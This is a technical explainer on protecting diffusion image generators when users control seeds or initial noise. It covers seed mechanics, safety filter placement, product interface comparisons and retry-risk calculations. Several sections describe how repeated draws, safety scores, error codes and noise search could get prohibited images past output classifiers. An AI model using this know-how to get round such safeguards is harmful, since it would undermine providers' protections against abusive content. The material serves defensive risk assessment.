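# Protecting image generators when users control the random seed

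## How a seed shapes an image and where safety measures act

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers, the initial noise, and removes noise over many steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Users rarely deal with the noise directly, but the interface may show them the seed, the integer that starts a random number generator and so determines the noise. Changing the seed while keeping the same prompt produces a different picture.

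Variation between seeds is mostly a convenience for people who make pictures, since they can replace a disappointing result with one more click. It is a problem for anyone who must block prohibited content, because the same prompt can give a harmless picture from one seed and a prohibited one from another. One clean result is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. A user can retry, which generates another image from fresh random noise that the user doesn't control, and some users can also choose the seed or supply the noise array themselves.

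### From an integer to a picture

Suppose a user asks a Stable Diffusion 1.x model for a 512-by-512-pixel image with seed 42. The software first passes the seed to a random number generator. (In PyTorch, the library behind much of this software, a single command seeds the generator for every processor in the machine.) The generator is a fixed calculation that turns a starting integer into a long list of random-looking numbers, and the same integer always gives the same list. Even seeds as close as 42 and 43 give unrelated lists.

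The software uses that list to fill the initial noise array with numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The array is smaller than the picture because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version, which an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, creates and later unpacks. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, the compression divides each side by 8 and keeps 4 numbers at every position. A 512 × 512-pixel picture therefore needs 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 noise numbers, though it contains 786,432 colour values. Other models use arrays of other shapes. For example, the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) start from 16 × 32 × 32 numbers for a picture of only 256 pixels a side.

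Meanwhile, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The denoising network uses the noisy array and the encoded prompt to estimate which part of the array is noise. The sampler, the rule that turns this estimate into the next array, removes some of the noise, and the slightly cleaner array goes back into the network. This cycle commonly repeats twenty to fifty times. The autoencoder then decodes the 16,384 numbers into a picture.

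Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to its Diffusers library, warns that even an identical seed does not guarantee an identical result. GPUs and CPUs use different random number generators, so Diffusers generates the noise on the CPU and then moves it to the GPU. A random number generator also continues its sequence from where it last stopped, so a second request produces a different picture unless the software resets the seed. A tester who records only the seed may therefore be unable to reproduce the offending picture.

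### Samplers with and without fresh noise

Whether the initial noise settles the picture depends on the sampler. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step from one array, $x_t$, to the next and cleaner one, $x_{t-1}$, in a form that covers both cases:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

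Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the finished image, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is its estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and $\alpha$ comes from a fixed schedule that rises to 1 as the image clears. In the last term, $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. If $\sigma_t$ is zero at every step, this term vanishes and the result is the DDIM sampler, which is deterministic. The same prompt and initial noise then produce the same image every time, as Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) explain in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*.

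With a suitable larger $\sigma_t$, the formula becomes the older DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, so one initial array can lead to many different pictures. The seed still determines the picture if the software draws the later noise from the same seeded generator. A user who supplies the initial noise therefore fixes all the randomness under DDIM, but only the first part of it under DDPM.

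*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2024) reports that switching between two seeds part-way through a 40-step run caused no visible change, and concludes that the initial noise accounts for nearly all of the seed's effect. But the test used DDIM, which in its standard form adds no later noise, so this result would be expected whether or not later noise matters in other samplers.

The number of steps also affects the image. Song and colleagues found that DDIM images generated from the same initial noise share high-level features whether the sampler takes few steps or many. This is only partly true of current large models. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (Duan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 4 changed the person, colours and layout, even though the initial noise was the same. (FLUX is a flow model, which is closely related to a diffusion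 model and also starts from Gaussian noise and removes it in steps.) Passing a safety test at one step count therefore doesn't guarantee passing at another.

Some image generators are autoregressive models, which, unlike diffusion models, build a picture piece by piece. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a random number determines which one it takes. Because randomness enters at each piece, these models have no initial noise array to alter. The seed instead starts the generator that supplies the random numbers. *Seed*, a documentation page from the hosting company Runware, describes this for autoregressive video models. Retrying with a new seed works as well on autoregressive models as on diffusion models.

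### Seeds are not interchangeable

*Golden RPG* (2026) describes how researchers came to see the initial noise as another input that developers can tune, after most had long assumed it carried no useful information.

Xu and colleagues supplied much of the early evidence on seeds. They generated about 46 million pictures, from 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds each, on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and on SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only one step. To rank the seeds they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the features of generated pictures with those of real photographs:

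$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features, for real (r) and generated (g) pictures. Lower is better. Over 10,000 Stable Diffusion 2.0 pictures per seed, the best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking largely held on a second set of 10,000 prompts, so luck is a poor explanation.

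A classifier trained to identify the seed from the picture alone was right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among 1,024 seeds. It is unclear which features the classifier used, and a heat map of the regions it relied on did not help. Some effects of the seed are easy to see, though. Across all sorts of prompts, certain seeds tend to produce grey pictures, add a border, or put a band of white sky at the top. For a given kind of object, the seed also largely determines position and size.

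The study's follow-up gives little support to the idea that some seeds are good and others bad. When Xu and colleagues drew seeds from a pool of 65 "golden" ones rather than at random, FID on Stable Diffusion 2.0 improved only from 19.33 to 19.05. Both scores are better than the best single seed's, probably because FID also penalises a lack of variety, and using one seed for thousands of prompts repeats the same compositions.

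Results for individual prompts support the same conclusion. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts on several models and scored them with PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. The prompt determined the range of possible scores, and the noise determined where in that range a picture fell. How well a given noise scored on one prompt hardly predicted how well it would score on another. The study measured preference, not safety, but if prohibited content behaves similarly, the troublesome seeds will differ from prompt to prompt, and a tester cannot rely on a single list of them.

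Experiments by Duan and colleagues suggest that an array of random numbers may suit one prompt and not another because its coarse part sets the image's composition. They split the initial noise into a coarse part, the averages of 2 × 2 blocks, and a fine remainder, then redrew one part while keeping the other and ran the generator again. When they redrew the fine part, the composition stayed the same, and early estimates of the picture had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 to the originals, where 1 means a perfect match in direction and 0 means no relation. When they redrew the coarse part, the similarity fell to within 0.04 of zero. This held on all four large models they tried. The composition also forms very early. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were already in place when the array was still about 97% noise, and the later steps filled in detail.

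On that account, a prompt is likely to go wrong when it specifies an arrangement that conflicts with the one the coarse noise favours. This fits other reports on demanding prompts. In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of generators' difficulty with placing several objects in set positions to unfavourable starting noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) cites earlier findings that the starting noise that works for such prompts often lies in small, scattered regions of the noise space.

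### Choosing noise by a score

If some noise suits a prompt better, searching for it can improve the picture, and many researchers do this openly. The simplest method is to try several candidates and keep the best. In *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion*, Tatsumi, Zeng and Watanabe (2025) rebuilt photographs from versions compressed for machine use. They tried five seeds per photograph and kept the one whose result was closest to the original, which raised pixel accuracy from 21.72 to 22.50 decibels. Judging the candidates halfway through denoising took less than half the time and still gave 22.21 decibels. Even the seed that looked best after the first of 20 steps was also best at the end more often than the one time in five expected by chance.

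Tatsumi and colleagues could compare results with the original photograph, but most users don't have one, so a model has to supply the score. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) does this without generating trial images. The software draws a pool of noise arrays, and a predictor estimates from the prompt and each array how much people would like the resulting image. The generator then runs only on the array with the highest estimate. Kim and colleagues use a similar method but pass several of the top candidates to the generator.

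The alternative is noise search, which adjusts the initial noise step by step to improve a score of the images it produces. *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) lists several related methods. ReNO uses a reward for picture quality. InitNO uses the generator's attention, its internal record of which regions respond to which words. NPNet avoids repeated adjustment by training a network in advance to alter random noise for a prompt.

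None of these methods works reliably. Wang and colleagues point out that a pool may contain no suitable noise, however long one searches, and that altered noise can drift away from the Gaussian distribution the generator expects. The scores are also imperfect, and Kim and colleagues note that the image with the highest predicted preference is not guaranteed to be the one people like most. In general, picking the top scorer from many candidates also tends to pick cases where the score is wrong.

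These methods work with any score, including a safety classifier's verdict. A provider could use that verdict to pick the safest of several candidates or to train the generator. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) takes the training approach, using reinforcement learning (training that favours highly rated outputs) to make a generator safer. A user could instead search for prohibited images that the classifier passes, a concern that researchers raised in 2024. This search can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because a designer who wants a better poster might also send the same prompt forty times with forty seeds.

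### Where the safety measures sit

The earliest safety measure is training-data filtering, in which the developer removes chosen kinds of image from the data before training the generator. CompVis warns that the training data for Stable Diffusion v1 contains adult material and that the model is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. A prompt filter checks the text request before or during generation. An output classifier checks the finished image and blocks it if it scores as prohibited. The classifier described in *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, DeepInfra's hosted copy of the model card, compares the image with a set of harmful concepts, each with a hand-set weight.

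Researchers group these measures differently. *SafeGuider* (2025) separates external defences, which reject a request or return a black image, from internal ones, which work inside the generator. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) separates interventions in the generation process from changes to the prompt. In its own method, a vision model inspects the latest picture and, if the picture falls short, rewrites the prompt for another attempt, so retrying can also help the defence.

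When users control the seed, it is more useful to compare safety measures by whether the noise can change their results. A filter that reads only the prompt gives the same answer for every seed, so if it wrongly lets a prompt through, users can retry that prompt as many times as the service allows. Training-data filtering and concept erasure change what the generator makes from any noise, though the size of the change may depend on the noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that current erasure methods generally ignore the structure of the noise and that erased content can reappear under other seeds. Only the output classifier checks the image that a particular seed produced, so its result can also serve as a score for choosing noise.

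## Establishing what the user can control

An output classifier's results can help a user choose noise only if the interface lets the user act on them. Two services with the same model and classifier can face different risks if one accepts a seed and returns safety scores while the other accepts only a prompt and returns an image or an error. Anyone protecting or evaluating such a system should first establish how much of the randomness the user controls and what information the service returns after each attempt.

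### Four levels of control

An interface gives users one of four levels of control: only retrying, choosing an integer seed, supplying the initial noise, or having the model's weights. Each level includes the abilities of the ones before it.

Users who can only retry a prompt cannot choose the seed. The provider runs the whole system, so it sees every prompt and every image, including the images it blocks. It can count a user's attempts, slow them down or close the account. Any training-data filtering, concept erasure, prompt filter or output classifier the provider uses stays in force.

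A user who can choose an integer seed can reuse one that worked or pass it to other people, who may then get the same picture on their first attempt. The provider can still observe and refuse everything it could before, and the same safety measures apply. It also benefits slightly, because a seed recorded with the prompt helps an investigator recreate the picture. But a fixed seed also removes random variation from comparisons between prompts. Midjourney's *Seeds* recommends locking the seed for this reason, comparing it to a control in an experiment. Someone probing a prompt filter can likewise use a fixed seed to tell whether new wording or new noise changed the result.

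At the next level, the interface accepts the initial noise array itself. The provider of a hosted model still runs the generator and all its checks, and can refuse an array that doesn't look like Gaussian noise. Most people with this control get it by running the software themselves. Many pipelines in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, for example, accept a ready-made noise array. A company that builds a service on such a library and passes every option through to its customers may give them control of the noise without meaning to.

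With an open-weight model, the user holds the parameters and runs the generator on their own machine. After the download, the provider can't see or refuse requests, although its licence may still forbid certain uses. The prompt filter and the output classifier are separate programs that the user can leave out. The effects of training-data filtering and concept erasure remain in the weights, but the user can train the model further and may bring back what these methods removed. The user can also calculate how a score responds to each number in the noise array, whereas a customer of a hosted model would have to infer this from trial pictures.

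These levels describe an interface, and one model can have several interfaces. A developer that offers an app and also publishes the weights has to rate each separately.

### Why seeds allow sampling but not gradual improvement

Users gain the most control over a hosted model when they can supply the noise itself instead of only choosing a seed. Neighbouring seeds give unrelated noise, so if seed 42 produces a promising image, seed 43 is no more likely than any other seed to improve on it.

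A little geometry shows how far apart the arrays are. Stable Diffusion's array of 16,384 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. For two independent Gaussian arrays $x$ and $y$ of $d$ numbers each, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2d$$

With $d$ = 16,384, the typical distance between two seeds' arrays is about 181, and each array lies about 128 from the origin. Seeds 42 and 43 give arrays about as far apart as seeds 42 and 9,000,000 do. Having more seeds to choose from hardly helps a user get close to a chosen array. Midjourney accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, but if each gave an array of this size, the closest one would still be about 97% as far away as the array from a randomly picked seed.

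A user who finds a promising seed can't improve on it by trying nearby seeds. They can only reuse it or draw again. After a thousand draws they can keep the best seed they found, but the next draw is no more likely to be good than the first was.

A user who controls the noise itself can instead alter the array slightly. Duan and colleagues found that redrawing only the fine part of the noise leaves the composition in place. Small changes therefore tend to give similar pictures with similar scores, so the user can see which change helped and build on it. The noise searches that improve picture quality rely on this, and a search against a safety classifier could too. Such searches work less well when the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, since two pictures may then differ for reasons unrelated to the user's change.

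Some features let users change the starting array gradually. Certain Stable Diffusion interfaces let users pick two seeds and blend their noise with a slider, so they can move between the two arrays in small steps. Some editing modes start from the user's own picture with noise added, so a small change to the picture makes a small change to the starting array. A provider should count either feature as at least partial noise control, even if the only field labelled "seed" takes an integer. A provider that wrote its own seeding code should also check that consecutive seeds give unrelated arrays.

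### What the user learns from each attempt

Search needs feedback as well as control. A service can return an image, a refusal, a reason code or a numerical score.

The service has to return an image, which reveals more than a provider might expect. Users can see whether the image contains what they wanted, and they can run their own classifier on it to get a score that the service never supplied. A provider that streams unfinished images has to check those too, because blocking the finished image doesn't undo what the user has already seen.

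A user who gets a plain refusal learns that the attempt failed, but not how close it came. This gives little guidance for a search in small steps, since most small changes will get the same refusal.

Reason codes narrow down the cause of a block. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a blocked request returns an error code and sometimes coarse categories such as harassment or violence. The error may also name the stage at which the block occurred. The stage can be more informative than the category for a user who can retry, because new noise won't help if the filter rejected the text prompt, but another draw might pass if the filter blocked only the generated picture. OpenAI withholds its classifiers' internal labels and scores, and it advises developers to show end users a generic message and keep the error details for logs and support. It also tells developers not to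 retry these errors automatically unless they change the prompt or the input images. This advice helps against an honest developer's customers, but a developer who is searching for a draw that passes still sees all the details in the error.

Numerical scores reveal the most, because they show which of two failed attempts came closer. Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images*, a guide to seeds in its Imagen model, describes scores in twelve categories, including violence and hate, for prompts and images that the filter let through. The scores are off by default, but the caller can turn them on. Google rounds them, which hides small differences. Imagen users could choose seeds, but the guide lists no noise input, so they could use the scores to rank separately generated images but not to guide a search over noise. The same scores would be considerably more dangerous in a service that accepted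 noise arrays.

An adjustable strictness setting can also give users feedback. If they can repeat the same picture at several settings, the setting at which the service starts refusing it is effectively a coarse score.

### What current products expose

Product documentation is rarely dated and can change without notice, so each date given here is a day when the documentation matched the description.

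OpenAI's image tools let users retry a prompt but not set the seed or supply the noise. The parameter list in OpenAI's *Create image* includes neither option. Users can request up to ten pictures at once, so a limit on requests allows up to ten times as many draws. Developers can also set moderation to "low", which filters less strictly than the default. Users can improve a picture gradually by editing it, since the tools accept an existing picture with further instructions. OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, so each round of editing gives it another chance to intervene.

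Midjourney lets users set a seed and look up the seed of any picture they have made. Its *Parameter List*, an undated page, includes a repeat setting that makes several sets of images from one prompt. Midjourney describes seeds as 99% identical in version 8.1, but warns users not to rely on them across sessions or in its faster Turbo mode. That unreliability makes a shared seed less useful to someone else. It also makes the seed a poor record for investigators, so a provider in this position should keep the picture itself.

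The network company Cloudflare offers two of the several versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, passing requests on to the developer. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* lists an optional seed and a single moderation tolerance for both input and output checks, from 0 (strictest) to 5, with a default of 2. Users can also choose between 1 and 50 denoising steps and adjust how closely the picture follows the prompt, which gives them more ways to vary the picture with a fixed seed. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [max]* has the same seed and tolerance settings but lacks the other two. Neither version lists a noise input.

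Adobe's Firefly service reveals seeds even to customers who didn't choose one. According to Adobe's *Terminology*, each successful response includes the seed of every image, which the customer can reuse.

Imagen, which Google sold through its Vertex AI cloud platform, added a SynthID watermark by default, a digital mark that people can later check for. Users had to switch it off before they could use a seed. This trade was awkward for safety because the users with the most control over the randomness produced pictures without the mark. Google could still log their requests, but a picture found elsewhere would be harder to trace. Users could also choose among three filter thresholds, including one that blocks only the highest-risk content.

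Imagen is probably no longer available. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* listed its generation endpoints as deprecated on 24 March 2026. On 5 September, Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* still gave the shutdown date as "as early as August 17, 2026". A Russian edition, *Как перейти с Imagen на модель Gemini Nano Banana*, gave 17 August as the firm date but still used the future tense on 24 November. In a forum post, *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* (2026), a user reported that the models could not be found from a new project on 3 August, although a request from an older project had worked on 27 July. These sources don't prove that the shutdown took place, but a provider planning a system should treat Imagen as withdrawn.

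The replacements are Google's Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana. Google says they return one picture per call and always add the SynthID watermark, so users can no longer get an unmarked picture. The newest, Nano Banana 2.1, became generally available on 6 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The migration guide does not make clear whether these models accept a seed, so the table omits them.

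| Product | Highest level of control | Seeds accepted | Feedback described | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT Image models | Retrying only | None | Image, or an error code with optional stage and categories | 21 September and 9 November 2026 |
| Midjourney | Choosing a seed | 0 to 4,294,967,295 | Image and its seed | 23 June 2026 |
| FLUX.2 [flex] and [max] through Cloudflare | Choosing a seed | Any integer up to 9,007,199,254,740,991, positive or negative | Image | 3 June 2026 |
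| Adobe Firefly API | Choosing a seed | Optional list of seeds | Image and its seed | September 2025 |
| Google Imagen | Choosing a seed, with the watermark off | 1 to 2,147,483,647 | Image, reason code, optional rounded scores | 2 May 2026 |

The size of the seed range has little effect on risk, because any of these ranges is large enough for a user who needs to try a few hundred seeds to find a failure.

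### A checklist for providers

A provider can record what its users control by answering eight questions. It should check the running service as well as the documentation, because an interface may accept undocumented settings. It should also answer the questions again with each release, because a release can add settings. For instance, according to Google Cloud, Google added a seed setting to its video model with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026.

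Tracing attempts to a person is harder when other companies build apps on the service. Thousands of people may then share one account, and the provider cannot tell one persistent user from many casual ones. OpenAI lets these companies attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, and Google introduced a similar label for its Gemini and Veo models on 11 November 2026, but neither helps if the company leaves the field empty.

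The completed example compares OpenAI's hosted models with Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight model, on a user's own computer.

| Question | GPT Image models through OpenAI's interface | Stable Diffusion v1.4, downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| How many draws can the user make? | Up to 10 per request, within the account's rate limits | As many as their hardware allows |
| Can the user choose or look up a seed? | The interface lists no such setting | Yes |
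| Can the user supply, blend or adjust the noise? | No noise setting, but users can edit existing pictures | Yes |
| Does the user hold the weights? | No | Yes |
| What does the user learn from a block? | An error code, sometimes with the stage and coarse categories, but no scores | Anything the classifier computes, including its scores |
| Can the user weaken the checks? | Yes, by setting moderation to "low" | Yes, by removing them |
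| Can the provider trace attempts to a person? | To an account, and to an end user if the developer supplies an identifier | No |
| Which safety measures stay in force? | Filters on prompts and on generated images | Only what training built into the weights |

The last answer for Stable Diffusion is not very reassuring, given the adult material in its training data. A company that hosts the same model on its own servers would need a separate column, because it could keep the prompt filter and output classifier out of users' reach and decide whether to let users set the seed.

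## Calculating how retries and search raise the risk

A provider that knows what its users control can estimate how likely they are to get a prohibited image. If users can only retry, the estimate depends on the chance that one try succeeds and the number of tries. If users can supply the initial noise, that calculation no longer holds, because each try can build on the last. The provider can still make a partial estimate, because geometry limits how far most noise arrays can be from one that produces a prohibited image.

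### Safety as a game

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe the problem as a game, as cryptographers often do when they define security. They designed it to judge training-data filtering, but it fits any prohibited property. The user chooses an adaptation, $T$, which is any change to the model $M$, such as further training. Leaving the model alone also counts as a choice of $T$. The user also chooses a strategy, $(P, Z)$, which is a probability distribution over prompts and initial noise. One round has four steps:

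1. The user adapts the model, which gives $M' = T(M)$.
2. The user draws a prompt $p$ and a noise array $z$ from $(P, Z)$.
3. The adapted model generates the image $x = M'(p, z)$.
4. A person or a program labels the image, and the user wins if the label is the one they wanted.

The label can depend on more than whether an image contains prohibited content. If the user also insists on photorealism, fewer images count as wins. If the service has an output classifier, an image should count as a win only if it also passes the classifier, since a blocked image never reaches the user.

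The interface determines what a user can choose. Users of a hosted model normally can't change the model, and their noise is ordinary Gaussian noise, so they choose only the prompts. Some providers also offer fine-tuning as a service, which lets users choose part of $T$. A user who has the weights can choose everything. With a deterministic sampler and unchanged checks, a user who reuses a successful prompt and seed wins every round.

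Ideally, no combination of prompt and noise array would ever defeat the protection. Creţu and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm this, because the theory of image generators is too immature for a proof and no tester can try every combination. They ask instead how long a given user would need to find one that works.

Let $r$ be the probability that one try succeeds. All of $n$ independent tries fail with probability $(1-r)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

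$$1-(1-r)^n$$

$Q_\alpha$ is the smallest number of tries that brings this chance up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$Q_\alpha = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The model is secure enough against this user if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time the user needs to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time to generate and judge one image, and $t_{\max}$ is a limit that the developer chooses. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example.

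For an open-weight model, they want $t_1$ to meet the limit almost by itself, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training a new one. But existing adaptation methods take less than an hour on hardware anyone can rent cheaply. For a hosted model, $Q_\alpha$ has to be very large, but in their filtering experiment, which used a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content, $Q_{0.95}$ was at most 12.

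Meeting the criterion gives limited assurance. The criterion covers only the strategies that the developer has tested, and a user with better prompts has a higher $r$. It also assumes that tries happen one after another, but a user with ten machines, or a service that returns ten pictures at once, can cut the time to roughly a tenth.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe any product. Suppose that a generator produces prohibited content in 7% of the images it makes from a certain prompt, and that the output classifier misses 5% of those. One try then succeeds with probability

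$$r = 0.07 \times 0.05 = 0.0035$$

or 0.35%. The system stops 99.65% of attempts, but the remaining risk adds up:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 198 | 50% |
| 855 | 95% |
| 1,314 | 99% |

If a service returns ten pictures per request, 20 requests are enough for an even chance. If generating and judging a picture takes ten seconds, a user reaches a 95% chance in less than two and a half hours. For reaching that chance to take 20 years at the same pace, $r$ would have to be about 1 in 21 million, roughly 74,000 times smaller than in the example.

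When $r$ is small, $Q_{0.5}$ is about $0.69/r$ and $Q_{0.95}$ is about $3/r$. Halving either the generator's failure rate or the classifier's miss rate therefore doubles the number of tries a user needs, but neither improvement protects much against someone who can make thousands of attempts. The provider gets some warning, because in 198 tries the generator makes about 14 prohibited images and the classifier catches about 13 of them. A limit on the account could therefore end the attempt early. If 198 users each try once instead, there is the same even chance that at least one succeeds, but the warning is weaker.

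### When the two safeguards fail together

Multiplying 7% by 5% is correct only if the classifier misses 5% of the prohibited images that this generator makes. A provider may instead have taken the 5% from a general test set. The prohibited images that the generator still makes after safety training could well be harder than average for the classifier to detect, particularly if the developer used a similar classifier to guide that training.

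Suppose that half the prompts ask for photographs and half for drawings, and that the classifier's test set has the same mix. Both safeguards are weaker on drawings:

| | Photographs | Drawings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator produces prohibited content | 1% | 13% | 7% |
| Classifier misses it | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 1.17% | 0.59% |
| Tries for an even chance | 6,932 | 59 | 118 |

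The averages are still 7% and 5%, but the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.59%, not 0.35%. A user who asks only for drawings needs 59 tries, less than a third of the 198 calculated from the simple product. The simple product can also overstate the risk. If the classifier missed 9% of photographs and 1% of drawings, the combined rate would fall to 0.11%. A provider can measure the combined rate directly by running the generator and the classifier together and counting the prohibited images that get through.

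### Why an average can mislead

For a single prompt, the retry formula is exact as long as the model and its checks stay the same, because every try uses fresh noise. Creţu and colleagues estimate $r$ as an average over many prompts, which works for the user in their game, who draws a new prompt for every try. But a tester who runs each prompt with many seeds can't use that average in the formula to calculate the any-seed failure rate, the share of prompts for which at least one seed fails.

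If nine of ten prompts never fail and the tenth fails on 3.5% of images, the average failure rate is again 0.35%, so the formula predicts that half the prompts will fail at least once in 198 seeds. The actual any-seed failure rate is 10%, because only the tenth prompt can fail, and it almost certainly will. Averaging overstates this rate whenever prompts have different failure rates, because repeated failures on one prompt don't add to the number of unsafe prompts. Real failures do cluster by prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, an erasure method called ACE failed on 12.3% of all images but on only 4% of those from prompts that had passed with a fixed seed.

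The lower any-seed rate is not very reassuring if the user can choose the prompt, because someone who has found the one bad prompt needs only 20 tries for an even chance of an unsafe image. A provider that relies on the average will overestimate the number of unsafe prompts and underestimate how quickly the worst one fails, so it needs a separate $r$ for each prompt, or at least for each kind of prompt.

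### How far away a failure can be

When a user supplies the noise, the risk depends partly on how much a harmless array must change to become one that fails.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied the closely related problem of why image classifiers give wrong answers after tiny changes to a picture. They assumed that a generator had made the pictures from Gaussian noise, so each noise array could be labeled with the classifier's answer for its picture. They then asked how far a typical array is from the nearest one with a different label.

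Their main tool, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to any region of the noise space. For an image service, the region of interest contains the arrays that produce a prohibited image which the checks let through. Call this region $A$, and let $A_\eta$ contain every array within a distance $\eta$ of it. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $a$. If $A$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, then

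$$\Pr(A_\eta) \ge \Phi(a+\eta)$$

Suppose 1 in 10,000 random noise arrays produces a failure. Since $\Phi(-3.72)$ is about 0.0001, $a$ is about −3.72. Setting $\eta$ to 3.72 gives $\Phi(0)$, or one half, so at least half of all noise arrays lie within 3.72 units of a failure. Setting $\eta$ to about 6.05 raises this lower bound to $\Phi(2.33)$, or about 99%.

These distances are small for arrays of 16,384 numbers, which have a typical Euclidean length of 128. A change of 3.72 units is less than 3% of that length. Spread evenly, it would move each number by about 0.03, while the numbers typically vary by about 1.

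Failures can be this close because Gaussian noise varies by only about one unit in any single direction, however many numbers the array has. Arrays lie far from the centre only because thousands of small contributions add up. Suppose every array beyond a flat boundary 3.72 units from the centre fails. Then 1 in 10,000 arrays would fail, but half of all arrays, those on the boundary's side of the centre, would be within 3.72 units of a failure.

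A flat boundary is the best case for the provider because a failure region of any other shape has at least as many arrays nearby. Fawzi and colleagues compare two ways of dividing the noise space equally between two labels. By their formulas, about 4% of arrays are within 0.05 units of the other label if a flat boundary separates the labels, but at least 99% are if the labels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard in 100 dimensions. Failures that form many scattered patches may therefore be much closer than the inequality guarantees.

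Making failures rarer protects much better against retrying than against small changes to the noise:

| Share of noise that fails | Random tries for an even chance | Half of all arrays are within | 99% of arrays are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 2.33 units | 4.65 units |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 3.72 units | 6.05 units |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 4.75 units | 7.08 units |
| 1 in a billion | About 693 million | 6.00 units | 8.32 units |

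From the top row to the bottom row, failures become ten million times rarer, so a user who retries needs ten million times as many attempts. But the median distance from an array to its nearest failure less than triples. A provider that accepts noise arrays also can't rely on an array's length to detect that a user has moved it towards a failure. Moving an array 3.72 units towards the flat boundary typically lengthens it by about 0.05, while the lengths of ordinary Gaussian arrays vary by about 0.7.

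Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real classifiers, using a generator that made pictures of house numbers from 100 noise numbers. According to the bound, changing the noise by at most 1.6% of its typical length would be enough to change the label for a quarter of the pictures. Their search found changes of 0.61% to 0.66% that did this, depending on the classifier. The bound gave the right order of magnitude, but each digit label filled a sizeable part of the noise space, so the test doesn't show how the bound performs for very rare failures.

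### A nearby failure may still be hard to find

The inequality shows that a failure is a short distance away, but not in which direction. The noise array has 16,384 numbers, so a step of 3.72 units in a random direction typically moves it only about 0.03 units towards any particular boundary. Without useful feedback, a user who controls the noise has little advantage over one who retries.

Some theorists have asked whether finding nearby failures could require too much computation to be feasible. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) describes a method that finds them in polynomial time when the input is made of independent parts, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The method measures distance by how many parts change, not by how far the whole array moves. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends such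 attacks to rarer failures, as long as their probability is at least one divided by a fixed power of the input's size. These results make it unwise to assume that a search for nearby failures is impossible, although polynomial work can still be far too much to carry out in practice.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched for pictures that a classifier would get wrong by adjusting the noise. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* reports that a poor starting point could trap the search and that a setting suited to one picture could fail on another. Their task was harder in one respect than that of a user who would accept any prohibited picture, because the new picture had to stay close to a given one.

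The number of tries a search needs can't be calculated from $r$, because the retry formula assumes independent tries and each try in a search depends on the results of earlier ones. A provider that allows noise control would have to run searches itself, count the images they generate and use that count in place of $Q_\alpha$ in the time criterion.

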